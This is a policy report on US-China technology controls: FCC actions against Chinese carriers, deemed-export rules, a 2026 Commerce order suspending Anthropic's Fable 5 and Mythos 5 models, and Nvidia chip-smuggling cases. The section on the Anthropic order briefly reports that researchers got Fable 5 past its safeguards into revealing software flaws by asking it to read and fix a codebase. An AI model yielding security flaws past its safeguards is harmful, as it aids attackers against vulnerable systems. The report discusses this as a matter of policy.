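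The evidence of actual misuse is weaker. The committee counted 108,891 events between January 2018 and May 2025 in which Chinese or Hong Kong networks announced American internet addresses without authorization, affecting at least 477 American networks. Networks that China Mobile controls accounted for 4,213 of them, about 4 percent. But networks also make false announcements by accident, and the committee doesn't claim that every event was espionage. The count also gives little indication of how much data took the wrong path, or for how long.

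The committee also looked for links to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign that breached several American telecom companies. Over four days in September 2024, it found a China Mobile network at least 192 times on routes to servers the hackers used. The committee does not claim that the company's American staff knew. A carrier of China Mobile's size would appear on routes to many servers, so this finding means little without a comparison to routes to ordinary servers.

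*US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who said the allegations lacked a factual basis and were based on a misunderstanding of how global communications work. That may be a fair criticism of the routing statistics, but it doesn't address the documents on equipment and remote control.

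### The objections to a ban

*China Unicom and US telecom group file objections to proposed FCC interconnection* (Qi, 2026) reports two filings opposing a blanket ban. China Unicom's American subsidiary told the FCC that Chinese carriers are the "primary gateways" for traffic between China and the United States, and that a ban would "fundamentally fracture" part of the global network. USTelecom, a trade group whose members include AT&T and Verizon, warned that the FCC could push traffic through "foreign or less accountable intermediaries" and leave American carriers with less visibility into risky traffic.

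USTelecom has a good technical point, even though its members, like China Unicom, have a commercial interest in exchanging traffic. When China Telecom hands packets directly to an American carrier, the carrier knows which network they came from and whom to call about an attack. If the packets arrive through an intermediary in a third country, they are mixed with other customers' traffic, and the American carrier has to ask the intermediary for help.

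Nobody seems to know how many connections a ban would cut. The FCC asked commenters whether other carriers interconnect with listed firms and what it would cost them to stop. China Telecom told the House committee that it had free peering arrangements with major American internet providers, mostly on a "handshake" basis without written agreements, so the FCC would have trouble finding every connection from contracts alone.

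### The votes on laboratories and phone numbers

The FCC did adopt two related measures in the autumn. On October 29, 2026, the commissioners voted unanimously to block Chinese laboratories from its certification program for wireless devices (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Most electronic devices must be tested before companies can sell them in the United States, and these laboratories tested more than 82 percent of the new devices approved in 2025. Manufacturers will have to move a great deal of testing to laboratories elsewhere.

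On November 19 the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (2026)). The FCC had said in December 2025 that it would look into restricting number authorizations for firms on the Covered List. It presented the new order partly as a way to curb illegal robocalls. China's commerce ministry called the decision "malicious" and warned that Beijing might respond (*China slams US ban on telecom companies* (2026)).

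The FCC held the second vote in the week that President Xi hosted President Trump in Shenzhen, which shows that it is willing to act against Chinese firms even when relations between the governments are improving. But neither vote changes how internet traffic crosses the Pacific, and an engineer in Shanghai doesn't need an American phone number to log in to a server.

### What a ban could do about interception

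A ban on interconnection that covered internet traffic would disconnect the Chinese carriers' routers from American carriers' routers in the same buildings. That would make it harder for a Chinese carrier to divert traffic between two American cities onto its own network. The ban would do much less to protect traffic to and from China, because that traffic would still pass through the state carriers' equipment in China.

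False BGP announcements could also still arrive through foreign networks, and the Select Committee on China concedes that the FCC can't compel those networks to withdraw them. The committee wants American and allied networks to check announcements against records of who may use each block of addresses, which helps no matter which neighboring network passes on the false route. It also asked Congress for a law and money to remove the carriers' remaining equipment, because the FCC's proposal alone would not require the carriers to remove it.

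### What it would mean for Chinese users of AI chips

No one has published measurements of how traffic would move after a ban, but the likely effects can be inferred from how networks choose routes. If China Telecom could no longer hand the engineer's packets to an American carrier in Los Angeles, it could pass them to a Japanese carrier in Tokyo, which would take them across the Pacific and hand them over in its own name. Her packets could also join an American cloud company's own network in Asia.

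The detour would hardly slow her down. Shanghai is about 10,400 kilometers from Los Angeles by the shortest route, and going through Tokyo would add less than 200. Going through Singapore would add about 7,500. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200,000 kilometers a second, so even the Singapore route would add only about 75 milliseconds to a round trip, which wouldn't matter to an engineer starting a training run.

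Congestion could matter more, because many Chinese users would crowd onto the remaining routes. At a fifth of the earlier speed of one gigabit per second, downloading 200 gigabytes of model weights would take a little over two hours instead of less than half an hour. A company with more data to move could pay for extra capacity or ship hard drives.

The FCC could block these detours only by requiring American carriers to refuse traffic from Chinese networks by any route, just as they must refuse calls from a phone company that the FCC has removed from the robocall database. Such a rule would nearly cut off ordinary internet communication between the two countries, and the FCC has not proposed it. Even under that rule, the engineer could connect to a computer in Japan and log in to the one in Virginia from there.

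A ban would have almost no effect on access to chips in Southeast Asia, where Chinese labs do much of their renting. Data sent between Shanghai and Johor normally travels through Asian cables without entering the United States. The remote access rule is the relevant restriction for those chips.

A ban would matter most to a Chinese customer whose servers are in a Chinese carrier's own space in an American data center. BIS's remote access rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States, and the carriers don't always know whom they are serving. A compliance officer at China Unicom's subsidiary told the committee that the parent company could order services for third parties in China, and said, "I do not ask the third-party's name". Most of the equipment the committee described was routers, switches and transmission gear, which cannot train a model. If such a customer had AI servers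 there, a ban could disconnect them from outside networks, but the customer could move them to an American company's data center nearby.

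## Restrictions on employees and foreign nationals

People who know how to design chips, run chip factories or train AI models take that knowledge with them when they move, and two US export rules address this. The deemed-export rule limits what foreigners in the United States may learn at work, depending on their nationality. A rule from October 2022 restricts the help that "U.S. persons" may give to advanced chip factories in China. News reports often confuse both with rules based on who owns the employer.

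### Three engineers in San Jose

Suppose a Shanghai company that makes chipmaking machines has a subsidiary in San Jose, set up under California law. Its engineers include Chen, a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa; Miller, a US citizen; and Tan, a Singaporean on a work visa. An American supplier sends the subsidiary confidential drawings of an etching machine, and BIS controls the technology in the drawings.

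*Nationality.* Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). If the subsidiary shows Chen the drawings, that is an export to China and needs a license. Showing them to Tan is an export to Singapore, which may not need a license or may qualify for a License Exception. Miller can see them without a license. Chen could too if she had a green card, because the EAR don't class US permanent residents as foreign persons. If she became a Canadian citizen instead, the release would count as an export to Canada.

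The October 2022 license requirement for AI chips does not cover deemed exports, but older controls on chip and computer technology can still apply to the same work.

*US persons.* Under the October 2022 limit, a US person is a US citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organized under US law, or anyone physically in the United States. US persons need a license to ship, service or otherwise support items for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if the items contain nothing American. Advanced chips here are logic chips made at 16 nanometers or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below. All three engineers are US persons while they are in San Jose. If the parent company moves them to Shanghai and puts them on its own payroll, only Miller remains a US person.

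The deemed-export rule applies regardless of who owns the employer, so Chen would need the same license to see the drawings if she worked for Intel. The US-persons limit does depend on the employer, because in October 2023 BIS exempted individuals working for companies headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries, unless the majority owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Miller would be exempt at ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, but isn't exempt here. The headquarters rule on AI chips covers exports, so it would not stop an American seller from delivering chips to the San Jose office for use there.

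| Engineer | Sees the drawings in San Jose | Supports an advanced Chinese factory from San Jose | Does the same in Shanghai for the parent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, on a work visa | License | License | No license under this limit |
| Chen, with a green card | No license | License | License |
| Miller | No license | License | License |
| Tan | Depends on the technology | License | No license under this limit |

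With a green card, Chen could see the drawings, but the US-persons limit would apply to her when she worked in Shanghai. The subsidiary would need a license to email the drawings to its parent whatever the engineers' status, because that is an ordinary export to China.

### What happened in Chinese chip factories

The US-persons limit took effect on October 12, 2022, five days after BIS announced it. Chip factories depend on equipment makers' engineers to install, adjust and repair their machines, and some of those engineers left at once. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research had pulled out staff stationed at YMTC, a flash-memory maker in Wuhan, and had stopped supporting machines already installed there. ASML told its American staff, including foreigners living in the United States, to stop serving all customers in China while it worked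 out which factories the rule covered.

Chinese companies also employed Americans directly. The Journal found at least 43 US citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many were engineers who had emigrated from China, built careers in Silicon Valley and then returned. The toolmaker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work, and the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave.

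A widely shared Twitter thread exaggerated when it claimed that every American in China's chip industry had resigned overnight and paralyzed it. Later in October, BIS explained that the limit didn't cover clerical and administrative work, and some of the suppliers' staff returned to factories that made older chips. The advanced factories also kept running, and by August 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing a 7-nanometer processor for Huawei's phones.

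Workers can also change their legal status. Gerald Yin, the founder of the toolmaker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's annual report in 2025 listed him as Chinese. The restriction probably did the most damage in its first months, before companies had replaced their American staff or those staff had chosen between their US citizenship and their jobs. Separate controls on chipmaking equipment took effect at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the disruption came from losing staff.

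### Control plans and licenses for foreign staff

An American employer must address the deemed-export rule before a foreign engineer starts work. Upadhyay (2026) explains in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that an employer filing an H-1B petition must state either that it needs no license to release technology to the worker or that it will get one before giving access. To answer honestly, the company has to classify its technology and check whether releasing it to someone of the worker's nationality requires a license. A careless answer leaves a misstatement in a government file. In one case Upadhyay cites, Boeing agreed to pay $51 million over violations that included transfers of defense data to foreign persons.

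Many employers write a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which information and how the company enforces those limits. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* lists six elements that BIS looks for in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In San Jose, the company might put the drawings in an encrypted folder that Miller can open and Chen can't, keep the machine in a locked room, and check the access records every few months.

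If Chen's job requires the drawings, the company applies for a deemed-export license. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion. They can approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan. Until they decide, the company has to keep Chen away from the controlled work. License exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries, but Just Security finds no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The State Department's policy is to deny weapons technology licenses for Chinese nationals.

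These plans work well for drawings, which are stored in a known place. But an AI model can produce controlled information in response to a question, so a company may not know in advance what an employee will see. For example, a researcher who tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon may receive controlled technical data if it can. Just Security therefore recommends that AI labs log employees' prompts and the models' responses, as well as who opens which file. It expects that most employees will never need controlled information.

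### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the deemed-export idea to entire AI models belonging to Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude.

In April, Anthropic began sharing Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, with selected organizations. In early June, it publicly released Fable 5, which has safeguards that refuse certain requests, including ones about cybersecurity. Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, was for the selected organizations. NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused* reports that Amazon researchers then found they could prompt Fable 5 to reveal flaws in vulnerable code, and that officials took this seriously.

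On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Under the EAR's definition of a foreign person, a Chinese citizen with a green card could in principle have kept using the models at work, while a British colleague on a work visa could not.

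Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the reported trick was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other companies' models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

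Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report. That risk is serious with a model that can find unknown flaws in software. But the restriction was poorly suited to it, because it treated Canadians like Russians and still allowed any American to use the same technique. It also shut out foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem.

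### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, the kind BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's H20. Such notices often concern specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the department cited. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a section of the Export Administration Regulations on military-intelligence users, which names particular countries. Neither had previously supported a worldwide license requirement for all foreigners.

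The bigger difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing also weaken the department's position.

The department could reply that access to a model eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign lab can put millions of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the EAR exclude the running version from the deemed-export rule. If difficult reconstruction doesn't count as a release for ordinary software, it is hard to see why it should for an AI model.

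The department's argument is much better for employees who handle the weights directly. The essay concedes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for some of Anthropic's own foreign staff and weakest for customers, who made up nearly everyone it affected.

On June 18, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global, a financial information company. On June 23, a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

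### How the order ended

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly lifted the requirement on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the public model.

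On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls in the June 12 letter (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to the German broadcaster DW. It is less clear what the company had to change. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what steps had satisfied the government at the time of the partial clearance.

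The department never conceded that it lacked the power to do this, and in the June 26 letter Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed. The department could send a similar letter to another AI lab at any time.

### A ban that officials considered, and help with vetting

Administration officials had already suggested a more direct restriction, barring foreign employees of American labs from the most advanced models, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security. After the industry objected, the president's June executive order on AI did not include the idea.

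The White House has offered help with vetting instead. About a week before the Anthropic letter, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting." Companies don't have to accept the offer, and the memorandum neither requires labs to vet anyone nor restricts whom they hire.

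Government help with vetting workers could avoid a problem in California, where most of the leading labs are. State law requires an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a worker's background to describe the inquiry, get written permission and let the worker ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company would not want to show a suspected spy the findings. Under Just Security's proposal, the government would keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

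As of early December 2026, no US export rule in force applies specifically to employees of Chinese-owned firms in the United States. The November remote access rule, the largest change since the Anthropic case, covers data centers and chip sales, as Tang (2026) describes in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Chen, who works at a Chinese-owned office in California, is subject to the same deemed-export rule as a Chinese engineer at Google.

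### Spies and researchers

The security argument for restricting foreign staff is based partly on criminal cases. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage for stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. In October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026).

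Labs are responding to state espionage by hiring people from US intelligence agencies. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about such threats, says states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries (Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Strider profits from fear of espionage, but others share the concern. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as a national responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions.

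However, Alfozan had a green card, so neither the deemed-export rule nor a ban on "foreign persons" as the EAR define them would have restricted what OpenAI showed him. Vetting based on travel, money and foreign contacts might have flagged a risk, if there was one. The State Department's arms rules already allow similar vetting in certain cases, in which employers screen staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries and don't reject them for nationality alone.

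One argument against these restrictions is that American AI depends on immigrants. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that as of July 2023 about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That figure overstates how many people a nationality rule would affect, since it includes naturalized citizens, green card holders and Americans with foreign degrees. It is still a sign of how much the field would lose if foreign students and researchers stopped coming.

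Chinese researchers are a large part of this group. Just Security, citing the Global AI Talent Tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, reports that 38 percent of researchers at leading AI conferences had first degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Just Security also reports that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That number looks too high. In the tracker's 2022 edition, 47 percent of top researchers had first degrees from China and 28 percent of top researchers worked there, so about half of the China-educated group had probably stayed or returned. The 72 percent may describe a narrower group, such as those who went on to graduate school in the United States.

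Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April for a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI workers. Speeding up green cards and citizenship would help labs keep staff, but the deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents, so vetting would become more important.

### China's exit controls

China, by contrast, worries that its own researchers will take what they know abroad. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, reports emerged that its staff were handing in their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarizes a later Bloomberg report that top researchers at other private companies now face the same demand. Their employers tell them their work may give them access to state or commercial secrets.

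The legal basis is unclear. Bloomberg reports that employers sometimes present the practice as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) describes measures from the Exit-Entry Administration, part of the Ministry of Public Security, that apply to founders, senior executives and leading engineers at companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both accounts could be true if officials issued instructions and left companies to carry them out. The Next Web describes the result as an informal exit ban without court review.

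Chinese authorities had also warned AI entrepreneurs against traveling to the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities feared leaks, American purchases of Chinese technology, and arrests of executives to gain leverage in negotiations.

China's controls limit people's movement, while the deemed-export rule covers what they may see. A leading engineer in Hangzhou who wants to join an American chip designer may therefore need Beijing's permission to leave and, for some jobs, a US license to start work. The Chinese controls protect secrets, but researchers who can't travel miss conferences and joint projects, and foreign scientists may hesitate to move to a country that might later keep their passports. Migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to The Next Web. Much of that period came before the reported passport demands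 and the Anthropic order, so other causes, such as visas, pay and better jobs elsewhere, probably explain a good part of the fall.

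## Smuggling routes and prosecutions

Some advanced chips reach China illegally. Smugglers order servers through a company outside China, lie about who will use them, and ship them on to China. The largest US prosecution so far began in March 2026 with charges against three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. In December prosecutors extended it to the dealings of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the center of November's political scandal.

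### The stages of a diversion

A diversion starts with a front buyer, a company that can order the servers without a license. The front buyer in the March indictment is a company in Southeast Asia identified only as "Company-1", according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Prosecutors say two Super Micro insiders directed Company-1's executives to place the orders.

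The front buyer then makes a false end-user statement, telling the supplier that it will use the servers itself. Many export restrictions depend on what the seller knows, so if the supplier believes the statement and has not ignored any warning signs, the sale looks like any other sale to Malaysia or Thailand.

The servers go to the declared country first. Asia Times (2026) reports that prosecutors in two March 2026 cases accuse the defendants of sending chips through Thailand. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, or about $268,000 on average, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Many smugglers evidently work on a much smaller scale than the Super Micro case suggests.

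After the servers have been delivered to China, the front buyer may still have to show them to an inspector. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants staged non-working "dummy" servers for inspections after the real ones had left.

### Where the known cases were caught

The table gives the allegations in five US cases and the point at which someone intervened.

| Defendants and date of charges | Goods | Where the scheme was caught |
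|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, August 2025 | H100s and other Nvidia chips, with at least 20 shipments under review | False end user: a US officer could not find the declared buyer in Singapore |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; ten servers with H100s and 50 H200s stopped | Before export, but only on the third and fourth shipments |
| Hsu, Gong and Yuan, announced December 2025 | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million, exported or nearly so | Partly before export: agents seized chips and cash worth over $50 million |
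| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Super Micro servers built for eight advanced chips | Charges came more than two years after a purchase order of December 2023 |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun, March 2026; Shao, December 2026 | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | After delivery |

The November 2025 case shows that a front buyer can be in the United States, where a sale needs no export license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. Prosecutors say the group used a real estate company in Tampa, Florida, that had never dealt in real estate, and received nearly $3.9 million from China. One defendant, Brian Raymond, ran a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Suppliers normally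 rely on licensed distributors to help screen customers.

In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors say a group bought chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States and other permitted countries. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company had pleaded guilty in October 2025.

Less is public about the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched the server model on a redacted purchase order to one listed on Super Micro's website. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro in either of the March cases.

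These cases are a poor guide to which checks work best, because there is usually no public record when a supplier turns away a suspicious customer or when a smuggler isn't caught.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed was the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until it split off in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data reported by Thairath, a Thai newspaper. More than half were Blackwell chips.

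The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that Megaspeed sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. That was not necessarily illegal at the time. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg investigation that found gaps between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the capacity of the data centers it had declared. Chips going to China could explain the gaps, but so could undeclared data centers or chips in storage.

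In December 2026 Reuters reported on 110 entries, totaling $13.3 billion, in Megaspeed's internal records from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) cautions that the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. Much of the money involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which rented computing power. Megaspeed bought much of its hardware from Aivres, a California company with ownership links to Inspur, the Chinese server maker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023.

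Some of the purchases match Apex's agreements exactly:

- Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded an order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Apex had an agreement covering 2,248 "computing modules".
- The subsidiary also ordered 249 modules with GB300 chips, a later Blackwell design, for $804 million. At $3.2 million each, these are almost certainly racks of 72 chips. Nvidia rates such a rack at 180 petaflops (180 quadrillion operations a second) at 16 bits, so 249 of them provide 44,820 petaflops. Apex's $1.1 billion supplementary agreement added exactly 44,820 petaflops.

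Megaspeed therefore seems to have bought at least some of its hardware to fill one Chinese customer's orders. That would not be smuggling if the servers stayed in Southeast Asia, but it is the kind of deal for which BIS can argue most strongly that the exporter already needed a license.

Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed's suppliers delivered, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained US licenses. The records do not show hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

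### The investigation from 2024 to 2026

The official timeline comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), which the two departments issued in mid-November in response to what they called inaccurate reporting. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

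Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before Nvidia did. Neither decision bound other suppliers. According to its records, Megaspeed placed the order for 249 racks with Aivres in July 2025, a month after Nvidia's ban. Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was completing its review of Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

Nvidia continued to defend Megaspeed publicly after the New York Times report in October 2025, denying that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

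BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to sell them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In the rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion but does not say that any diversion occurred. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and will contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

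BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone, so it could have listed Megaspeed much earlier. After agents questioned Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, a listing would have given suspects little new warning of a criminal investigation. During the 17-month delay that followed, any supplier without its own ban could keep selling to Megaspeed, as long as the sale met the other rules.

### The December indictment

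The case that reached Megaspeed began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom the U.S. Department of Justice called a "fixer". UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that court papers put the orders placed through the Southeast Asian front company at about $2.5 billion, of which at least $510 million worth later went to China. Some later accounts describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

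On December 8, a court unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says he coordinated shipments to China and used his companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and Chinese customers. One of those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department, as reported in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

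The indictment says Megaspeed "purports" to be a legitimate cloud company but helps divert Nvidia technology to China. It also alleges that the scheme continued despite Super Micro's ban on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance process, and Liaw asked him to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors also say that Liaw pressed compliance staff who had raised concerns to "speed up their compliance review" (Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion*, an Associated Press report). If these allegations are true, Super Micro was right to ban Megaspeed, but its own co-founder helped Megaspeed get around the ban.

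Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. In November the company said it conducted "legitimate and lawful business" and had systems to comply with US export rules. Super Micro blames "three rogue individuals", according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

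Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export control laws. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but no court has ruled on Megaspeed's or Liaw's part in it.

### The Nvidia chief's resignation and testimony

Nvidia chief Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who left Megaspeed in August 2025. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies and Reuters could not verify. The December indictment does not name her or accuse her of wrongdoing, but it refers to an "Owner-1" who appears to match her description.

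The relationship matters for policy because the US government relies on Nvidia to screen its customers, and Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Inquisitr cites an Associated Press report that President Trump had intervened on his behalf.

In the first week of December Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Days later prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had helped divert them. Both could be true, since prosecutors had private messages between the defendants that Nvidia may never have seen. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia has nevertheless delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export control violations.

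The Business Times describes the criticism of Huang as bipartisan. That criticism helped get the three export control bills into the annual defense bill. Huang had long been the industry's most effective advocate for looser controls, and the scandal weakened him just as Congress was settling the bill's text.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore does not directly enforce American export rules, but lying to a supplier can be fraud under its own law. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers worth $390 million would end up (Zuhair, *NVIDIA’s “High-End” AI Servers Worth $390 Million Apparently End Up in Malaysia*). K. Shanmugam, then the home affairs minister, said the servers had gone to Malaysia but that investigators did not know whether they stayed there, according to Fortune (2025). For a fraud charge, prosecutors need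 only prove the lie and do not have to trace every server to China.

Singapore was also still investigating Megaspeed in late November 2026, according to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and the government planned tighter rules (Fortune (2025)). That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export, transship or move American AI chips through the country. This gave it a law of its own against sending chips on to China, but a permit system does little to stop smugglers who declare the cargo as something else.

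Malaysia has been more hesitant about Megaspeed. Its trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations and invited anyone with credible information to share it, according to Cryptopolitan. The ministry said this before the US indictment and Malaysia's customs check of November 2026.

### BIS's enforcement capacity

The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have an "extremely strong track record" against chip smuggling. By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations. The departments also report an eighteenfold rise in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export cases, however, and a few large corporate settlements could account for much of the increase.

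BIS is small relative to the trade it has to police. Megaspeed's $804 million order for 249 racks was larger than BIS's annual budget, which also has to cover enforcement for machine tools, aircraft parts and thousands of other products. BIS has few officers abroad. Each covers several countries and needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a site.

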